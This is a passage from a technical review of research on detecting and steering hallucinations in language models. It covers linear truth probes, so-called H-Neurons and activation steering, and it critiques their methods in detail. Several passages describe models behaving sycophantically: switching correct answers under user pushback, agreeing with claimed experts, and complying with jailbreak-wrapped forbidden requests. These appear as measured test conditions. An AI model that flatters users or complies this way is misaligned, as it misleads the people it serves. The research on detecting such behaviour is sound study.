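*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) popularized the idea of a general "truth direction". It reported that models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), Marks and Tegmark's own probes did worse on new datasets, although training on statements together with their negations helped. The 2025 paper also cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), whose probes lost roughly 20% in accuracy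 when the statements included negations.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the problem with negation depends on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

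Ying and colleagues credit Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) with explaining such failures by a two-dimensional subspace. For example, the first coordinate might track whether a sentence is true, and the second whether it would be true without the word "not". If a true plain statement is at (1, 2) and a false one is at (−1, −2), the difference between them gives the probe (2, 4). "Paris is not in Spain" is true but would be false without "not", so it is at (1, −2). The probe gives it a score of −6 and wrongly classifies it as false, although the first coordinate alone would have classified it correctly.

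Training on more varied data should help a probe find the general direction. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly between tasks.

Ying and colleagues themselves tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. They failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

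- In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as the lies.

A single probe trained on all the tasks did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe's failure to transfer between tasks doesn't rule out a general direction. The second conclusion is right, but the joint probe is weak evidence for a shared signal. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, so training can often combine several unrelated directions into one that works on every task in the training data. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be such combinations, and warn that new types of deception could still evade a broadly trained probe.

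In their comparison of models before and after post-training, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected answers that changed to suit the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. The scores were only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Some of the separation between kinds of error therefore seems to come from post-training.

### Why error signals may differ by task

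Most of those statements came from another model, so the probes mainly show how Llama processes falsehoods it didn't write. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested probes on models' own answers, using ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama families. The datasets cover trivia, film roles, maths, film reviews, pronouns and questions about supplied text. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

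Most transfer scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a shared signal, because the transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that uses only the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of its answer. The main exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills, such as trivia and film roles, or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth.

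The baseline weakens the case for a universal direction but doesn't rule one out, because two detectors can perform equally well and still make different mistakes. A stronger test would be to check whether adding the probe's score to the baseline improves detection.

Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but not to or from the biology and maths sets. The cosine between probes was above 0.7 for two of the factual sets and below 0.5 for most other pairs. They call these other pairs "near-orthogonal", which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

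More importantly, when they trained a probe on six of the datasets, it scored much lower on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also scored lower, as did a nonlinear detector made of 16 small networks. The two-number example shows why a joint probe needs this test, and theirs failed it. Liu and colleagues succeeded with more than 40 datasets, so six may have been too few.

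On tasks they weren't trained on, Azizian and colleagues' probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of trials. A more cautious cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

Later evidence is also divided. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions for school science, biology and popular misconceptions in five models and finds no pair with a cosine above 0.31, but ordinary cosines predict transfer poorly. For probes on small sets of neurons, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports transfer scores of 0.63 to 0.87 between three question-answering datasets, while *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds signs of separate pathways for different subjects.

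The best transfer scores come from *TriLens* (2026), a detector that measures uncertainty inside the model. It converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and computes their entropy. Across 12 transfers between four benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.848, and every score was above 0.79. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.678. If such detectors transfer between datasets because they measure uncertainty, they should struggle when a model is confidently wrong.

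### Confident errors

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes confidently despite knowing the answer. They took trivia-style questions from two datasets, kept those a model answered correctly in repeated attempts, and asked them again in a different context. In one context, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard test, and the prompt contains spelling mistakes.

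They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from hallucinations, and between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still fell on the confident side. In the child setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had one of at least 0.9.

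According to the Bob prompt, guessing is better than not answering and Bob only needs to pass, so a wrong answer might be in character. The child prompt has no similar wording to explain a wrong answer. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors in both settings. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with under 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

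Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in the output and trained no probe, so their result doesn't rule out a signal of error inside the model. *HACK* (2025) proposes sorting all hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is, which would make it easier to test detectors separately on hallucinations the model is certain about.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

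They also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. On trivia questions where Mistral-7B usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random. On a pronoun task, the figures were 70% and 30%. Activations can therefore indicate which answer is correct even when the model rarely gives it, but the signal is weak for trivia.

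### Errors that come from recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest why confident errors are hard to detect. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned a strong link between the two. The same link helps it answer correctly that he studied there. If probes detect whether the model is recalling something, they can't tell these answers apart.

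To test this, they asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. The rest were unassociated hallucinations, such as a guess about the birthplace of someone the model has no information about. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

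They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA.

| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

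Popularity alone detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, so much of what a probe detects there may be how familiar the name is. Associated errors, which the probes mostly miss, are mostly about well-known people. For the most popular group, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about three in ten hallucinations.

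Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused of questions it had answered correctly.

The paper's original title, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, was too strong, since an AUROC of 0.69 is poor but clearly better than guessing, and 0.93 is high. The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors also creates some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. They point out that other interventions, which they didn't use for sorting, show the same similarity.

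Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe may also miss information that appears later, because it uses the final layer at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens of the answer itself. Cheang and colleagues also didn't check whether the model could answer correctly when the question was worded differently, so some associated errors may be failures to recall a fact the model knows, and others may be falsehoods it learned in training.

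### Signals from the model's own method

A probe can use any activation that happens to predict errors in its training data, even one the model doesn't use to answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the steps a model uses to solve a task.

In one task used by Huang and colleagues, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. It has to compare the price with each limit, and swapping activations between questions can show where it stores an intermediate result. In a method they call counterfactual simulation, Huang and colleagues copy that part of the activation from a new question into questions the model has already answered correctly. If the answers change as the method predicts, the model probably handled the new question properly too.

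They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten changes to the prompts. It did best on eight of the ten. The table shows AUROC for one change to each task, with the best of several confidence scores for comparison.

| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
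| Working out which name comes next, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe for the price task had scored 0.96 on unchanged prompts, so a high score on familiar data was a poor guide to how it would handle a new currency format. Counterfactual simulation held up better, but it needs a known mechanism for each task. On unchanged exam questions, which have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format, it was no better than confidence scores. All ten changes also stay within one task. Huang and colleagues therefore show how to make a detector of errors in one task more robust, but they don't show that different kinds of hallucination share a mechanism.

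### Which failures share a signal

The evidence for a shared signal is strongest for fabricated answers. Probes transfer among sets of factual questions, and they readily detect guesses about people the model has little information about. Name familiarity and output uncertainty could explain most of these results, so the shared signal may indicate missing information rather than falsehood.

Failed recall only partly shares that signal. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) tracked the correct answer through the layers of a model that sometimes got a known fact wrong. The correct answer ranked first 30% of the time when the output was wrong and 78% when it was right, so failed recall can produce a detectable difference inside the model. But probes do little better than guessing when a strong association produces the error or the model keeps repeating it.

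Probes that detect departures from a supplied text transfer unevenly, even within that kind of hallucination. *Grounding Probes* reports that probes trained on one collection of such errors reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another collection. AUROCs were lower on dialogue (0.68 to 0.80) and summaries (0.64 to 0.70), although the training data had included summaries.

The evidence for a common signal is weakest for reasoning errors. Probes trained on maths can detect maths mistakes very well, but Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between maths and factual questions. Orgad and colleagues found some transfer from trivia to maths, which they couldn't explain, but probes didn't transfer equally well from maths to trivia.

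## Small sets of neurons that predict hallucination

A linear probe usually gives some weight to every number in an activation, so it doesn't identify any particular part of the model. Gao and colleagues claim that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. They call these H-Neurons and argue that the same neurons make a model too willing to comply with its user.

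### Choosing the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

The next step measures how much each neuron contributes at each token. A feed-forward network's output is a sum of vectors, one from each neuron. If neuron j adds the vector hⱼ and the whole output is h, then

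contribution of neuron j = |hⱼ| / |h|

where the bars stand for a vector's length. If a neuron adds (3, 4) and the whole output is (6, 8), the lengths are 5 and 10 and the contribution is 0.5. A neuron that added (−3, −4) would also score 0.5. The measure captures how strongly a neuron acts but not which way it pushes the output.

For each response, the researchers average a neuron's contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. Only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses count as positive examples. Correct answers and the surrounding words are all negative examples, which should exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. Logistic regression then looks for the weights that minimise

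−log(probability of the correct labels) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero if λ is large enough. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and the published share of H-Neurons is 0.02 per thousand, or about nine neurons.

### Accuracy compared with random neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, web search questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things. Half the responses in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier using random neurons, then the accuracy of one using the same number of H-Neurons.

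| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62% / 78% | 56% / 72% | 59% / 76% | 81% / 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61% / 81% | 57% / 71% | 53% / 70% | 57% / 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% / 77% | 60% / 71% | 56% / 71% | 57% / 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% / 84% | 59% / 69% | 62% / 72% | 58% / 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% / 70% | 53% / 63% | 53% / 66% | 51% / 43% |
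| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% / 83% | 59% / 67% | 67% / 74% | 70% / 97% |

H-Neurons do better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they do worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues say the advantage holds for every model and test, which overlooks this case.

The high scores on questions about invented things may also be less impressive than they look. The only faithful response to such a question is to decline or to query the name, so the classifier may just be separating refusals from answers, which anyone can do by reading the response. That would help explain how random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 81%.

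A random set of nine neurons is a weak baseline too. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the set in four models, using medical questions. Neurons chosen for their individual predictive power predicted hallucination clearly better than random ones from the same layer only in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, the two kinds of set did equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

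Part of that result may come from pooling four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B hallucinated on 5% of the questions in one dataset and 74% in another, so a probe could score well just by identifying which dataset a question came from. Meditron's probe had an AUROC of about 0.78 on the pooled questions but under 0.6 within each of the two sets of exam questions. The Llama result is more convincing because its probe scored at least 0.77 within every dataset.

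### Before post-training

To find out when H-Neurons arise, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers trained on chat models and applied them unchanged to the base models, the versions before post-training. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on trivia. Post-training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. In Mistral-Small, H-Neurons changed less, on average, than about 97% of all neurons did. In the Gemma and Llama models, the figure was only somewhat above the 50% expected by chance.

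This is good evidence that pretraining produces the information the classifiers use, which would be unsurprising if that information is something like how familiar a name is. It is weaker evidence that over-compliance starts in pretraining, because the researchers changed the neurons' activity only in the chat models.

### Two neurons with the same information

The L1 penalty can make a set of neurons look more special than it is. Suppose neurons A and B make identical contributions to every answer. The classifier's score then depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 2, these three choices give exactly the same predictions:

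| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three, so it gives no reason to prefer A to B. The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves the general version of this result and notes that when several variables are highly correlated, L1 regression (the lasso) tends to select just one of them.

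Real neurons are not exact copies. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the L1 solution is unique with probability one if the measurements come from a continuous distribution. But tiny differences in the sample can still determine which neuron the classifier selects. Suppose neuron A is higher by 1.01 on average in hallucinated answers and neuron B by 0.99, and the two otherwise vary together. To separate the two kinds of answer by 2 points, the classifier needs a weight of 1.98 on A alone or 2.02 on B alone. The L1 penalty is slightly smaller for A, so A gets all the weight and B gets none. With another sample of questions, the averages could easily be reversed, and the researcher would report B as the hallucination neuron.

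### Five checks on H-Neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues propose five checks for claims of this kind. They apply them to H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which was one of the six models in the original study, and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family.

The classifiers still detected hallucinations, using only two to nine neurons each. The AUROC for Gemma was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower, from 0.61 to 0.96. Cavus and colleagues say that some of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare their AUROC minus 0.5 with a different quantity from Gao and colleagues, the accuracy of H-Neurons minus that of random neurons.

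The labels also differ. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as an incorrect response, so a question the model declined ten times would go into the hallucinated group. The 0.97 on BioASQ is also somewhat suspect, because the classifier may have learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, as Kossen and colleagues' probes apparently did.

Three of the checks concern the choice of neurons within one dataset. The table gives the results for Gemma.

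| Check | Sign of a problem | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between sets from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| H-Neurons that also rank near the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner that the classifier had left out, as in the two-neuron example. On the overlap measure in the second row, two sets of ten neurons that share six score 6/14, or 0.43, so resampling the trivia questions changed roughly a third of the set. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs are rules of thumb, but all three checks show a problem on every dataset.

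One of the other two checks compares the effect of changing H-Neurons with the effect of changing random neurons from the same layers. The other is whether the same neurons are selected across datasets and models. In Gemma, the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, which would be extremely unlikely if both sets were drawn at random from 348,160 neurons. The trivia and web question sets shared one, and the biomedical and web question sets shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. The best candidate for a more general role is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which appeared in Gemma's trivia and biomedical sets and in MedGemma's biomedical set.

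Classifiers can work on a new dataset even when the neuron sets don't overlap. A classifier trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical ones. The most natural explanation, which Cavus and colleagues also favour, is that many neurons contribute to the signal, which occupies a subspace (a small group of directions). Each run then finds a few neurons that happen to measure it well. This supports the claim that a few neurons can predict hallucination, but not that a model has one particular set of hallucination neurons.

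That subspace may not extend to very different tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi used the same general method on five models and six tasks. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same task, but 0.563 when they came from different ones. Classifiers trained on trivia scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the other tasks. However, those tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't necessarily a hallucination.

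### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They then measured how often the models complied in four situations:

- **False premises:** the model answers a question about something like a cat's feathers without correcting it.
- **Misleading context:** the model follows a passage that contains fabricated information.
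- **Pushback:** the model gives a correct answer, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong one.
- **Harmful requests:** the model gives harmful information in response to one of 390 forbidden questions, each combined with a jailbreak prompt.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, though not always steadily. In the pushback test, for example, Gemma-3-4B's compliance rose and then fell. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

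Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents a manufacturer for "volor pri octacap" because the user asked for one. This would explain why neurons found using trivia questions also affect responses to harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons in the same way, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. None of the four tests measures how often the model answers ordinary factual questions wrongly. The misleading-context test is also an awkward test of hallucination. It uses false passages from FaithEval, a dataset by Ming and colleagues (2025), and Gao and colleagues count an answer that follows the passage as over-compliance. But such an answer is faithful to the text in the prompt, so a model that stopped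 giving it would produce more intrinsic hallucinations.

Later experiments that measured factual accuracy directly showed little benefit. The table shows the results of Cavus and colleagues, who used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-Neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-Neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
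| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Switching off H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in the other model. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compares switching the neurons off with leaving them alone, not with changing random ones. In Gemma, the random neurons alone lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Doubling H-Neurons also lowered accuracy in both models. If these neurons simply controlled hallucination, doubling them and switching them off should change accuracy in opposite directions.

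These results don't refute the over-compliance reading. If switching off the neurons makes a model decline more often, it may give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The accuracy figures can't show this, because abstentions and wrong answers both count as failures. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would test the reading better.

Two other experiments found no clear effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off H-Neurons in three models, the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant advantage for targeted changes over control conditions in any of them. However, some combinations had too few hallucinations for a reliable test.

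Correlated neurons may explain why. If a classifier selects neuron A and leaves out B, switching off A doesn't remove B's contribution. But two neurons can be active together and affect the output differently, so a high correlation doesn't prove that B can replace A. Steering along a whole direction doesn't require choosing between them.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports a more promising result with a method designed for correlated neurons. Chen, Quan and colleagues combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty (Zou and Hastie's elastic net), which tends to keep correlated variables together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a citation. No neuron met the 60% threshold when they shuffled the labels.

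Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But doing the same for years and venues lowered accuracy by 2 and 6 points, and it hardly changed accuracy for DOIs, the identifiers of published papers. Each condition used only about 100 citations, so a 6-point change is about six citations and could easily be due to chance. Switching off the targeted neurons worked better than switching off random ones for four of the five parts of a citation, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

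Turning the title neurons up fourfold had a much larger effect, cutting title accuracy to 4.7%. But it also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so it probably disrupted the model's recall of citations in general.

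## Steering: whether adding or removing a direction changes hallucination

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can test this by adding or removing the direction while the model runs. If hallucination rises and falls with the change, the direction is at least part of the cause. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on single neurons by scaling H-Neurons up and down.

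### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Let h be an activation and d a direction of length 1. Adding the direction means replacing h with

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. Projecting the direction out means subtracting however much of it the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The arrow (0.6, 0.8) from the first section has length 1. The red dot at (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, so projecting the arrow out subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The blue dot at (1, −2) has a projection of −1.0 and moves to (1.6, −1.2). Both dots now have a projection of zero, so later layers of the model can't use this arrow to distinguish them. Adding the arrow instead moves both dots by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

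Adding the direction therefore tests whether more of it is enough to make a model hallucinate, while projecting it out tests whether the model's different behavior on the two kinds of question depends on it. A direction could pass one test and fail the other, for example if the model has a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

### Controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) makes this comparison and keeps each random vector fixed across all the test questions. This control may still be too easy to beat, because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Most random vectors point mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and steering there may have little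 effect. A harder test is to use a direction taken from real activations for an unrelated property, such as the difference between French and English text.

A researcher also has to measure fluency and general ability, to rule out the gibberish and blanket refusals mentioned in the first section.

Finally, pushing one way along the direction should increase hallucination, and pushing the other way should reduce it. The reduction is much better evidence than the increase, because damaging a model can easily make it wrong.

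In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same prompts many times and selected those that led to both right and wrong answers. Copying (patching) an activation from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch corrected a wrong answer in at most 33.3% of trials, and in 16% on average across layers, with 24 trials per layer. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But rerunning these prompts without a patch gave a right answer only 10.4% of the time, so a disturbance that just returned the model to its usual behaviour would also make most right answers wrong. Akarlar tested control patches only in wrong runs, so they can't rule this out.

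### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to steer a model towards truth. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions to train a probe on each attention head, one of the separate units that make up attention in a layer. At every token, they then pushed the activations of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes towards the true side. Each push was α times the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction of the push.

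Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, this score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the published scores imply that informative ones fell from about 93% to 84%.

Steering LLaMA-7B along the direction between the averages of the true and false answers raised its score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. However, Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately, and the random push changed the model's token probabilities far less, so the two pushes weren't equal in size. When both methods were limited to 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5%.

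The same directions slightly improved multiple-choice scores on three other datasets, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, for example. This suggests the effect isn't limited to popular misconceptions, though choosing between supplied answers is easier than writing one.

### A direction for unsupported summaries

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for a single direction. It concerns intrinsic hallucinations, where a text departs from a document. An observer model, which can be different from the model that wrote the text, reads the document followed by its continuation. A linear probe then uses the observer's activation at the final full stop to estimate whether the document supports the last sentence.

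They used two sets of news articles with summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and ContraTales, a set of short stories they made themselves. At the start of one story, Jack has been bald for ten years. He then goes to the barber shop for scalp oil in the consistent ending, or for a haircut in the contradictory one.

Their measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinated) with recall R (the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags):

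F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. If half the sentences are hallucinated, as the paired design implies, a detector that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.67.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | ContraTales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On news, the probe beat the best alternative, a method based on attention patterns, by 5 to 8 points. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for counting words that don't appear in the story and 0.48 for the attention method. But 0.75 isn't far above the score for flagging everything. A larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.84.

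Training the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 consistent stories raised its score from 0.75 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues describe the test stories as unseen, but the training may have included their correct endings. If half of the set's 2,000 examples are consistent, the 1,000 training stories would be all the consistent ones.

A probe trained on one news set worked almost as well on the other, whereas word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. The probe therefore transfers between sources, but the same kind of model wrote the hallucinated sentences in both sets, following the same instructions. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how a probe trained on news performs on the stories, which would be a better test of whether one direction works for both news and stories.

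They also traced which parts of the observer drive the probe's score. For each component, they multiplied its output u by the gradient g of the score:

contribution = g · u

If a component's contribution is 2, making its output 1% larger should raise the score by about 0.02. For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the feed-forward networks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it, on all three datasets. Attention heads had no consistent effect. O'Neill and colleagues call this late-layer activity, but the model has 42 layers, and these are only the last ones before the probe. The pattern explains how an observer model arrives at the probe's score when it reads a text, but not why another model hallucinated when writing it.

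### Fewer hallucinations or more repetition?

O'Neill and colleagues tested steering with a probe they had trained on Gemma-2-2B. They had the same model summarise CNN/DailyMail articles and added the probe's direction once, at layer 10, as the summary began. They tried strengths from −60 to +60 and generated 128 summaries at each strength. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained a hallucination, and software checked for repeated phrases.

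| Strength | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetitive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | under 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

Steering can raise or lower hallucination substantially. But when 84% of summaries are repetitive, at most 16% can be both faithful and free of repetition. Most of the apparent improvement must come from repetitive summaries, which can avoid false claims by repeating one correct sentence but aren't useful.

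O'Neill and colleagues' own data suggest why this happens. They ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text. The highest-scoring passages had no clear pattern, but nearly all the lowest-scoring ones contained repetition. The passage with the lowest score repeats a question about healing spells in a game word for word. The direction may therefore track whether text is new or repeated, rather than whether it has support.

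That reading would also explain the detection scores. In the news sets, hallucinated sentences by design add a detail that isn't in the article, while faithful ones restate the article, so new content almost always signals hallucination. In ContraTales, the hallucinated detail is no newer to the story than the faithful one (a haircut versus scalp oil, for example), and the probe does much worse. It still beats the simple baselines there, so novelty may not fully explain its scores.

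A test could separate the two explanations by comparing false sentences built entirely from the article's words with faithful sentences that state a valid inference in words the article doesn't use. A false sentence could, for example, swap the company that sued with the company it sued. If the direction tracks whether the article supports a sentence, it should still flag the false sentences and pass the faithful ones.

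O'Neill and colleagues obtained the hallucinations by giving a GPT-4.1 model an article and its summary and telling it to replace one sentence with another containing a made-up detail. This creates a further difficulty, because such sentences may have a recognisable style. As an earlier section described, Lee and colleagues' direction for supplied falsehoods did no better than guessing on answers that the model itself had written.

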